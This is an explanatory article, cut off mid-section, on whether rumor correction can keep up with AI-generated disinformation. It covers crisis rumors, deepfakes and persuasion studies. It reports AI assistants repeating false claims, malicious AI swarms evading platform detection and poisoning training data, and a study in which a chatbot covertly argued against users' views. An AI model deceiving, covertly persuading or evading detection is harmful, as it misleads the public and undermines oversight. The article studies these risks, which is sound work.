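# Rumor correction as a check on AI-generated disinformation

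## Rumors, corrections and synthetic media

Rumor correction means publicly denying, checking or clarifying unconfirmed claims in circulation. Bystanders, officials, reporters and professional fact-checkers all do it. It matters most in the hours after a disaster or an attack, when a false report can send people to the wrong place or turn them against an innocent person. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made convincing false material easy to make, and researchers disagree about whether correctors can keep up.

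### The terms

A rumor is an unverified claim in circulation, and it can be true. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* that some computing papers have used the word only for false claims. They keep the older usage, in which a rumor may turn out to be true, partly or wholly false, or may never be settled. Users of Twitter (now X) spread both true and false rumors after an earthquake struck Chile in February 2010. Some reported a tsunami at Iloca and Duao, which the authorities at first ignored. The tsunami was real, and Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013), in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, count it among the most devastating parts of the disaster. Others passed on false news that the singer Ricardo Arjona had died.

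A more recent rumor concerns the nationwide halt to US flights on November 13, 2026, which came amid a string of technology outages. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) describes the public suspicion of hackers and the administration's denials. Rahmanan's *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (2026) sets out the official account, in which a contractor installing a router overwhelmed an aging network and the government has found no evidence of an attack. Those findings are preliminary.

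Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, people wrote on Facebook and Twitter that a local Holiday Inn was sheltering unaccompanied children, but parents who went there found nobody (Hunt, Wang and Zhuang, 2020, *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing through Twitter*).

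Disinformation is the narrower case, in which the person spreading a claim knows it is false. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) established that a website registered only hours after the attack had credited an invented man, Edward Crabtree, instead. Whoever made up Crabtree was spreading disinformation, while the users who believed the article and shared it were spreading misinformation. Disinformation is the hardest of these labels to apply with confidence because researchers can usually see the post but seldom the motive. That is one reason Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, prefer to start with the term "rumor". It lets responders act on a claim before they know whether it is true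 or what the intent behind it was, and they lose less credibility if the claim proves correct.

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. One image that circulated after the Bondi attack appeared to show a makeup artist putting fake blood on Arsen Ostrovsky, a supposed "crisis actor". According to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*, the image was AI-generated and Ostrovsky was among the wounded.

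Miscaptioned media are genuine images or footage with a false account of what they show. Australian users shared a video of fireworks in a Sydney suburb as proof that "Islamists" were celebrating the Bondi killings, but officials said the fireworks were for Christmas (Malay Mail, *Misinformation spreads after Bondi attack*, 2025). *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts misleading pictures and videos on X into miscaptioned, AI-generated and edited, with the edited group falling between the other two. A photograph retouched by hand belongs in the edited group, and would count as synthetic only if AI had done the retouching.

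How a file was made does not determine whether the claim attached to it is true. An attack on Riyadh's airport on October 8, 2026 destroyed a Saudia airliner. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) found that footage of the missile's impact was fake but that the photographs of the aftermath were real. A correction that calls the video fake is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that nothing hit the aircraft.

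### Why disasters and attacks suit the question

Much of the evidence on correction comes from crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology during disasters, attacks and other emergencies. Reuter and Kaufhold's *Crisis Informatics* (2023) traces the term to a 2007 work by Hagar. Palen and Anderson's *Crisis Informatics* (2016) presents the field's central idea as people's inventive use of their own phones and accounts to cope with uncertainty.

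Rumors spread quickly in an emergency because many people want facts at once and almost nobody can confirm any. Borkotoky (2026) writes in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that when flash floods and mudslides struck Nepal on August 26, 2026, debris hit the valley floor around 8:30 a.m., and by lunchtime someone had posted a video falsely presented as footage of the disaster.

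Rumors and corrections posted online are time-stamped, so researchers can study how people reacted after the fact. Earlier researchers had to have participants in place before a rumor started. Castillo and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets from about 716,000 users, covering the Chile earthquake and the three days after it. For *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) gathered about 10.6 million tweets from the week of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. Their coders read every distinct tweet about a given rumor and marked whether it affirmed the claim, denied it or stayed neutral. Most counts of corrections rely on this kind of hand-coding.

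The Twitter records are incomplete. Twitter capped the Boston collection at 50 tweets per second at several points. Hunt and colleagues, who studied two hurricanes in 2017, repeated their searches every three days because Twitter returned only some of the past week's posts. Zubiaga and colleagues also distinguish rumors that emerge during breaking news from long-standing ones, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, which survive years of rebuttal. Correction times measured after a bombing are of little use for understanding long-standing rumors.

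### From wartime rumor to the self-correcting crowd

The study of rumor surged around the Second World War. In a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman argued that rumor grows with the importance of a subject to the people concerned and with the ambiguity of the evidence about it. They later expressed this as R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is importance and a is ambiguity. Because the terms are multiplied, a rumor should stop spreading if either falls to zero, which gives officials a reason to publish clear facts early. In the laboratory, Allport and Postman had one person describe a picture to a second, who told a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings.

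The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought the laboratory chain was a poor model of rumor in a real crisis. In *Improvised news* (1966), he treated rumor as joint problem-solving by people who cannot get enough news from official channels. They pool what they know, discard what does not fit and settle on the most plausible account. His encyclopedia entry *Rumor* cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, where many reports became more accurate as they spread because the men checked them and stopped listening to unreliable tellers. But Shibutani thought that under intense excitement, as in a catastrophe, people relax their judgment and accept whatever suits the mood. He also wrote there that denials usually fail, since a rumor does not develop unless it is plausible.

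Social media revived the optimistic half of this view. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010), in *Twitter Under Crisis*, reported that after the Chile earthquake users questioned false rumors more than true news, and likened the Twitter community to a "collaborative filter of information". The blog iRevolutions considered this promising for projects that tried to validate crowdsourced crisis reports in real time. The hypothesis that ordinary users collectively challenge and suppress false rumors became known as the self-correcting crowd. Starbird (2016), in *Unpacking the Self-Correcting Crowd*, described a plan for software to find false rumors by looking for posts that disputed them.

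Both the hypothesis and the plan assume that most participants are honestly trying to work out what happened, but some are not. In *Misleading Ourselves*, Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024) studied rumors about the 2020 and 2022 US elections and coined the term "manipulated sensemaking" for the way disinformation exploits people's ordinary efforts to interpret confusing events.

### Who corrects

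A correction channel is a kind of actor or system that publicly denies or corrects false claims. Eight of them recur in research and reporting on online rumors:

- Bystanders, who come across a false claim and dispute it. During the 2017 hurricanes, Twitter users linked to news stories to rebut a rumor that shelters were checking immigration status.
- The person or body that the rumor concerns. A Sydney man who shared a name with one of the Bondi gunmen saw his own photograph circulate as the killer's, and denied it on Facebook and in a video.
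- Officials. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, named al Ahmed as the Bondi hero at a press conference.
- Journalists, who report the event itself. Australia's ABC interviewed al Ahmed's parents.
- Fact-checkers, who investigate particular claims and publish verdicts. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the Crabtree name to its source for the fact-checking desk of the news agency AAP.
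- Crowd-written notes, chiefly Community Notes on X, which users write and rate and which appear under misleading posts.
- Platforms, which can label or remove posts. Full Fact rated the fake-blood image false under a Facebook scheme that uses outside fact-checkers.
- AI assistants, which people ask whether a claim or a picture is real.

Any of these can also spread the error. In Chile, the authorities were wrong about the tsunami. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reported that Grok, the assistant on X, repeated the Crabtree name after the attack and described the genuine video of al Ahmed to users as looking like an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reported that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude all identified the fake-blood image as authentic.

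The eight channels are also not fully independent, because some use others as sources. Bystanders cite the press, and Chrysidis and colleagues found Community Notes that link to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. A mistake in one channel can therefore be repeated in another, with a citation.

### Four ways to measure a correction

Correction lag is the time from a false claim's first appearance to its correction. It depends on whether the lag is measured to the first correction or to the one that settled the matter. A stranger may deny a claim within minutes, while the police take a day to confirm the facts. Chrysidis and colleagues measure the time from a post to the first note anyone writes about it, which is shorter than the time until readers see a note.

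The misinformation-to-correction ratio is the number of posts repeating a false claim divided by the number denying it. It excludes neutral posts and open questions, and it counts every post equally, regardless of how many people read it.

Reach is the number of people who see a claim or its correction. Researchers seldom have that number, so they use views or reposts instead. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, the sheriff of Polk County, Florida, posted that officers would check IDs at shelters to keep out sex offenders. The post was accurate, but many readers took it as a threat to undocumented immigrants. The post and its follow-up received 4,247 and 7,075 retweets, while a clarification two days later that nobody would be turned away for lacking ID received 14.

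Effect on belief is the change in how many people accept the claim, and researchers can measure it only by asking them. Allport and Postman did so almost by accident. On February 20, 1942, they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government admitted, and 68 percent thought so. Three days later President Roosevelt broadcast a speech denying the rumors. On February 25 they questioned a second, equivalent group. About 44 percent of those who knew of the speech still believed the rumor, compared with about two thirds of those who did not. This gap may overstate the speech's effect, because students who sought out the speech may already have trusted the government more.

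A correction can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose that during a flood, a post at 9:00 falsely claims that a town's bridge has collapsed. The claim reaches 40,000 townspeople, and half of them believe it. Residents near the bridge start denying it at 9:04, and by the afternoon 200 posts dispute the claim while 600 repeat it. The residents have few followers, so their denials reach only 2,000 of the 40,000. At 15:00 the town council posts one denial, which reaches 30,000 of the others. Among people who see either denial, the share who believe the claim falls from 50 to 20 percent.

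| | Residents' denials | Council's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 4 minutes | 6 hours |
| Posts repeating and denying the claim | 600 to 200 | 600 to 201 |
| People reached | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Believers remaining in the town | 19,400 | 10,400 |

A researcher who recorded only lag and ratio would rate the residents highly and give the council little credit, even though its single post removed fifteen times as many false beliefs. But that post came six hours late, after drivers had spent most of the day avoiding a safe bridge.

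## The case that AI fakes will overwhelm correction

People who expect AI fakes to defeat correction describe two ways this could happen. Each is a threat model, a security term for a description of who could do harm and how. In the content model, falsehoods become so cheap, realistic and well targeted that correctors cannot answer them in time. In the corrector model, AI damages the correctors and the evidence they rely on, so corrections fail even if false claims become no more common. Many writers hold both views, but evidence against one may not weaken the other.

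### Too many fakes to answer

The content model is a chain of premises:

1. Generative AI lets almost anyone make false text, images, audio and video at very little cost.
2. The results are realistic enough that most people cannot tell them from genuine material.
3. The makers can tailor each falsehood to the people they want to mislead.
4. More falsehoods therefore circulate, and they spread fast because people like to share what is new and alarming.
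5. Checking a claim still takes people time, so corrections come too late, reach too few of those who saw the falsehood, or never come. *The argument assumes that correction fails here.*
6. People believe the falsehoods that nobody has corrected for them.
7. The public therefore holds more mistaken beliefs than before, and acts on them.

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) gave an early reason to expect the first premise to hold. They argued that a dangerous technology stays in few hands only if it needs something scarce, such as plutonium. Deepfakes, AI-made recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did, need only know-how, which spreads through published research and easy-to-use software. Kate Starbird, the crisis researcher who had studied the self-correcting crowd, said in Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* that generative AI made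 it "extremely cheap and easy" to produce content for a disinformation campaign, including messages aimed at particular audiences.

Chesney and Citron supported premise 4 with a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Bots retweeted both kinds equally, so the difference came from people. Chesney and Citron also described information cascades, in which people pass a claim on because they assume others have already checked it.

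The argument depends mostly on premise 5. One version of that premise is about volume. Şimşek (2026), a background paper for the Partnership for Information and Democracy, covers the problem under the heading "The Economic Asymmetry Between Fabrication and Verification". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fact-checking desk can investigate 20 claims a day. If 15 arrive each day, it answers them all. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a day, and after a week 70 claims are waiting. A new claim will then wait three and a half days, and most emergencies are over by that time.

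But the fact-checking desk could start with the 20 claims that the most people have seen, and one verdict can answer a thousand copies of the same claim. The volume of AI fakes therefore overwhelms correction only if it includes many distinct claims that matter. Tailoring is important to the argument because if thirty versions of a lie are each shown to a different small group, none may ever look widespread enough to check.

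Another version of premise 5 depends on timing and requires only one good fake. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoints" for short periods in which people make choices they cannot take back. Their example is the football player Laremy Tunsil, who may have lost as much as $16 million when someone released a genuine video of him smoking marijuana just before the 2016 draft. A fake could do the same damage, and a correction the next day would not reopen the draft. In the 2017 French election, by contrast, hackers whom Chesney and Citron identify as Russian released stolen and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign early enough for his team and the press to point out the flaws.

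A correction can also arrive in time but fail to reach the people who saw the fake. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which people who had read a false story almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, also holds that corrections rarely travel as far as fakes. Her evidence is the Twitter study, which supports her claim only indirectly because it compared true stories with false ones rather than corrections with fakes.

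Correction has sometimes worked against fakes, so the content model needs an explanation of why it would stop working. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor, tearing up a shooting target so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron think the harm was limited because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, journalists were following the story closely, and the fakes were poor. Even so, many people believed them. Better tools remove the third protection. The other two depend on the event. After a flood in a remote valley, there may be no original image to compare and no reporter on the scene. People who live in the valley, though, can see whether a bridge is standing, and the content model largely leaves them out.

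### Crowds that are not there

The corrector model does have implications for bystanders. Its fullest statement is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January, which describes a new kind of influence campaign. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying what they say and how they say it, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms at once.

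Older bot networks worked by repetition. Operators scripted and scheduled nearly identical posts from many accounts so that a platform's algorithm would treat the message as popular. The article's example is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that cost, slow pace and the difficulty of revising messages limited such operations, and that AI can remove those limits. One operator could run thousands of personas. AI agents could work around the clock, mapping a social network, finding a receptive community and picking up its slang. They could also test millions of small variations in wording and keep the ones that work.

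Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts because the accounts behave too much alike to be independent. AI agents that write differently from one another, post at different hours and have their own realistic portraits may escape detection.

The comparison with 2016 has a gap, because it depends on why the Russian campaign failed. AI could fix clumsy messages, but better writing would not help much if the campaign mostly reached people who already agreed. The paper argues that swarms could join new communities and win followers there, but this is a prediction about how people will respond to them. It also does not attribute the Russian result entirely to technical shortcomings, since part of the aim was to spread uncertainty and distrust.

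A swarm most directly threatens independent judgment. Suppose 101 residents each judge whether a bridge in a flooded town is still standing, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy one neighbor, it is right 60 percent of the time. Now suppose that 60 residents correctly say the bridge is standing and 41 say it has fallen. Twenty fake accounts saying it has fallen would reverse the apparent majority without changing any resident's mind. A crowd's ability to correct itself depends on readers being able to take disagreement as a sign of doubt among real people. The rumor-finding software that Starbird planned in 2016 would flag a true report if a swarm disputed it.

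Schroeder and colleagues describe several other ways in which swarms could disable correctors:

- Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or academic with abuse tailored to the target. By the time monitoring teams can separate the campaign from real criticism, the target may have withdrawn from public life.
- Swarms could fill the web with false articles for AI developers to collect as training data, a tactic called "LLM grooming" after the large language models behind chatbots. AI assistants would then repeat the falsehood to people who asked them to check it.
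- Operators may even welcome exposure, because news of a fake crowd makes people suspicious of real ones. Users can then dismiss a genuine bystander's denial as the work of a bot.

The authors doubt that honest people could compete evenly by running swarms of their own. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and honest operators cannot impersonate people or exploit their biases. The authors would allow defensive agents that carry clear labels and answer to independent oversight, but only where someone has detected and verified manipulation. A flood of defensive posts could drown out the human voices it was meant to protect.

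### How much of the swarm argument anyone has seen

The article reports that AI-made deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites. Few people read these sites, which suggests that the network's operators are writing for the programs that gather AI training data. In laboratory studies, language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs.

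*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, a companion essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, three of the same researchers, cites a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 X accounts posing as Americans, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. It also cites Doublespeed, a start-up that offers to coordinate thousands of social media accounts, and apparently leaked documents about GoLaxy, an influence system built on data harvesting and AI personas. These cases show that people are building and selling parts of such swarms. As the essay describes them, none has all five features in the definition, and none includes a measurement of its effect on what the public believed.

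The harms to democracy are forecasts, and the *Science* article calls them "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. An earlier draft with the same title, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), was bolder. It said that one adversary "can" operate thousands of personas, where the published version says "could". The draft also states the argument about exhaustion most plainly, contrasting AI's "infinite, expendable machine time" with the finite and emotionally taxing work of people. The published article adds forces that push the other way. If feeds fill with AI posts, readers may return to professional journalism and verified outlets, in which case bystanders would lose influence as correctors and reporters might gain it.

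### Recordings that no longer settle anything

Correctors also need evidence, and the best evidence is often a recording. Rini notes that people learn most of what they know about public events by taking someone's word for it, which philosophers call relying on testimony. This is reasonable because careless or dishonest speakers can lose their reputations. Recordings add to the pressure to be careful and honest, and Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop", a last check on what people learn from testimony.

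Recordings discourage lying in two ways. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. More often, people speak carefully about public events because somebody might have been filming. Rini thinks this pressure matters more than the occasional exposure.

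Rini expects deepfakes to weaken both through what she calls backstop crises, public disputes over whether an important recording is real. These can happen even if no one believes a fake. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents said the video was machine-made. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. After enough disputes like this, she argues, people will treat any recording, even a real one, like a painting, only as trustworthy as whoever made it. Speakers will then have less reason to fear exposure, and listeners will have less reason to believe strangers.

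Chesney and Citron make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They predict a "liar's dividend," in which people caught out by a genuine recording will escape blame by calling it fake. The dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. This is a problem for correctors, because teaching people to doubt videos also helps politicians deny real ones.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry to viewers. He uses an account by Brian Skyrms in which, roughly, a signal carries information about something if it changes how probable that thing is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bribery accusations are true, and that footage turns up for 50 of the true ones.

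| Convincing footage for the 900 false accusations | Chance that an accusation with footage is true |
|---|---|
| 1 case (faking is hard) | 50 of 51, or 98 percent |
| 100 cases (faking is easy) | 50 of 150, or 33 percent |
| 450 cases (footage is as common for false accusations as for true ones) | 50 of 500, or 10 percent |

In the last row, the footage gives the viewer no information, since 10 percent of all the accusations were true to begin with. The genuine videos are still as accurate as they were in the first row. On this account, anything that lets viewers exclude the fakes, such as reliable provenance data, would restore some of the lost information.

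People have faked photographs for a century without destroying trust in what others say. Stalin's staff removed fallen comrades from pictures, and Photoshop later let anyone do the same. Rini gives four reasons why deepfakes might still destroy that trust. Video grips people more than still images do. Fakers can now produce a second and third recording on demand, so corroborating footage no longer proves much. They can also produce fakes in bulk. Her most interesting reason is that people kept trusting photographs because anyone who doubted one could ask for video. She told Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that "we're falling down one ledge at a time" and that there might not be another ledge below this one.

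Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Rini's conclusions and Fallis's, and argues that deepfakes are not especially good at producing believable political misinformation. Rini herself calls her claims about backstop crises speculative and somewhat vague. The strength of her case depends largely on whether viewers come to doubt all recordings equally or keep trusting those from a known source. If a news agency has checked a video and people trust the agency, the video can still settle an argument. But people would then be relying on the agency's reputation where they once relied on the recording alone, and according to the corrector model, AI can attack reputations too.

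### Official assessments

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, is the most thorough official assessment, and it is more cautious than either model. It describes real-world use of AI to influence people as documented but not yet widespread, and finds little systematic evidence that such efforts work better than human ones. About 1 percent of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody recognized as AI-made, and it doesn't measure how many people saw each post.

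The report bears on several premises of the content model. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-written persuasion is about as effective as human writing in experiments, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes their finding that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify. Both findings support the first half of the argument. Tailoring has weaker support: some studies put its advantage at about 3 percentage points, while others found little or none. The most damaging point, which concerns premise 4, is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so free writing may not do much to increase what people see. Bengio and colleagues say that the risk could rise sharply or level off.

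Their evidence is a weaker test of the corrector model. A swarm doesn't need to produce a large share of all misleading posts if it can sway the few conversations in which people are deciding what to believe, and the liar's dividend could grow without any new fakes.

### What each model predicts

Researchers could tell the two models apart by measuring the same things over several years, as AI fakes become cheaper and better.

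| Measure | Content model | Corrector model |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made share of misleading posts | Rises sharply | May stay low |
| Correction lag | Lengthens as distinct false claims multiply | May stay short |
| Reach of corrections | Falls further behind the reach of falsehoods | May hold steady |
| Effect on people who see a correction | Stays about the same | Shrinks, as people distrust the corrector or the evidence |
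| Belief in genuine recordings | Need not change | Falls, and denying real footage pays off |
| Number of people who correct | Need not change, though their queues grow | Falls, as harassment and fatigue drive them out |

The content model is the easier one to refute. If AI fakes multiply while corrections arrive as quickly as before and reach as many people, premise 5 is wrong. The claim about fake crowds is much harder to test, because a successful swarm looks like a group of ordinary users. If investigators expose few swarms, the tactic may be rare, or they may be missing most cases. The claim about belief in recordings is easier to test, because researchers can show people genuine footage, with and without a denial from the person in it, and ask what they believe.

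## The case that correction and limited attention will contain AI fakes

Skeptics accept much of the content model, including that AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce and that many of them look real. But they doubt that lower costs will help falsehoods reach many more people, or that the falsehoods will change many minds when they do. Most of their arguments are about attention and persuasion, and correction plays a smaller part.

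### Why more falsehoods need not mean more believers

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) answer fears that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argue that a falsehood has no effect until someone sees it, and people can look at only so much. Anyone who wants misinformation can already find more than they could ever read, so there is no unmet demand for AI to satisfy. According to the studies they cite, the average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they seek it out.

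Skeptics of the AI threat point out that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother with it, because a crude fake that supports the story they want to tell is good enough. AI can also help reliable outlets. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that the source matters more than picture quality, so a shaky phone video from the BBC persuades more people than a polished one from a stranger.

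AI makes it cheaper to write personalized messages but not to deliver them, and personalized political advertising has had small effects at best.

The argument about quantity is weakest in a crisis, when people want more facts than anyone can confirm and extra supply should therefore matter. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more influence in "data voids", subjects with little available information, though they see no reason why it would beat genuine content there, which assumes that genuine content exists. People also don't always choose what they see. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that people come across health claims on social media without looking for them. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

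### What happened in the 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt it. Simon and Altay collected the counts that researchers, platforms and fact-checkers published afterward:

- In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.
- In the United Kingdom, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral AI fakes or deepfakes during the general election.
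- In the United States, about 6 percent of the examples of election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected involved AI.
- Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's elections.

Slovakia is the hardest case for this argument. Two days before the 2023 election there, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. The clip's effect is unknown. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both its spread and the result. But it was the kind of late fake that Chesney and Citron had warned about, and there were only two days to correct it.

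Like the 1 percent figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these counts omit unrecognized fakes and the number of people who saw each fake. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

AI also had little to do with some of the year's worst disaster rumors. PolitiFact reported in December 2024 that the security researcher Bruce Schneier did not think AI had played a leading role in the falsehoods about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. But another researcher it interviewed thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

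In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, some of which involved candidates openly using AI to translate their speeches. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They concluded that distribution is the bottleneck, because a propagandist still needs followers, advertising or press coverage, and AI made none of these cheaper. The fakes that do spread mostly reach people who already agree with them.

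Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates apply to one fake at a time. According to PolitiFact, the New Orleans magician who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said the audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes. A thousand fakes would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but only $1,000 at $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the thousand fakes still compete for the same viewers. That argument holds for a national election but is weaker if each fake is meant for a different town. They also acknowledge that the database may have many missing entries.

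*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason for the calm. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Both risks are much smaller for anonymous accounts.

### Whether fakes will end trust in recordings

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, disputes the prediction that fake video will wreck people's ability to learn from recordings. The argument rests partly on the long history of faked photographs and partly on a view of why recordings deserve trust. Rini treats a recording as a check on what people say, but Habgood-Coote thinks recordings themselves depend on social norms about how people film, edit and publish. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* argues that a deepfake is therefore evidence that some people break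 those norms, which is bad news but no reason to doubt recordings in general.

This is reassuring only if most people who make and share recordings follow the rules and viewers have some idea who does. New technology doesn't directly change the first condition, but the second is harder to meet when an unknown account posts a clip from a flood and nobody can trace who filmed it.

Simon and Altay extend the point to the liar's dividend. Politicians denied genuine evidence long before AI, and a denial works mainly when the audience already trusts the person making it.

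### Persuading a reader and reaching one

In July 2025 Simon and Altay wrote that AI persuaders were not necessarily better than the most effective existing messages. Experiments have since made that claim outdated, at least for people who sit down and read the messages.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. When told to supply facts and evidence, the models moved opinions 10.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person never added more than 1 point, which supports the skeptics. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

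*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. A chat raised support for making undocumented immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The comparison is uneven, because the typical chat included more than 600 words from the chatbot while the video lasted at most a minute.

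AI also persuades better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. It came from supplying more information than a human can type, so it depends on the other person reading it all.

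AI can change people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The two experiments had a total of 14,779 participants. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the researchers suggest that the main obstacle outside the laboratory may be getting people to have the conversation.

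Participants in these four studies were paid to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, had US voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

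Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift could have been due to chance.

Part of the difference arose because four in ten people in the stealth group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But those who did see one shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so a passing remark was also far less persuasive than a full discussion. The hidden arguments also made users less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it.

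The experiment tested one restrained instruction on one subject. It also used a chatbot, which could raise the subject only when the conversation gave it an opening, whereas a social media feed shows people posts they didn't ask for. All these opinion experiments measured views on policy, such as basic income, rather than factual beliefs, such as whether a bridge has fallen. Most people have no political reason to want the bridge standing or fallen, which could make a false report easier to plant and easier to correct. Scientific American reports that in related studies of voters, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this guess.

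### Which premises have aged

Much of the skeptics' evidence predates the video models and AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Only some of their premises depend on what AI could do at the time.

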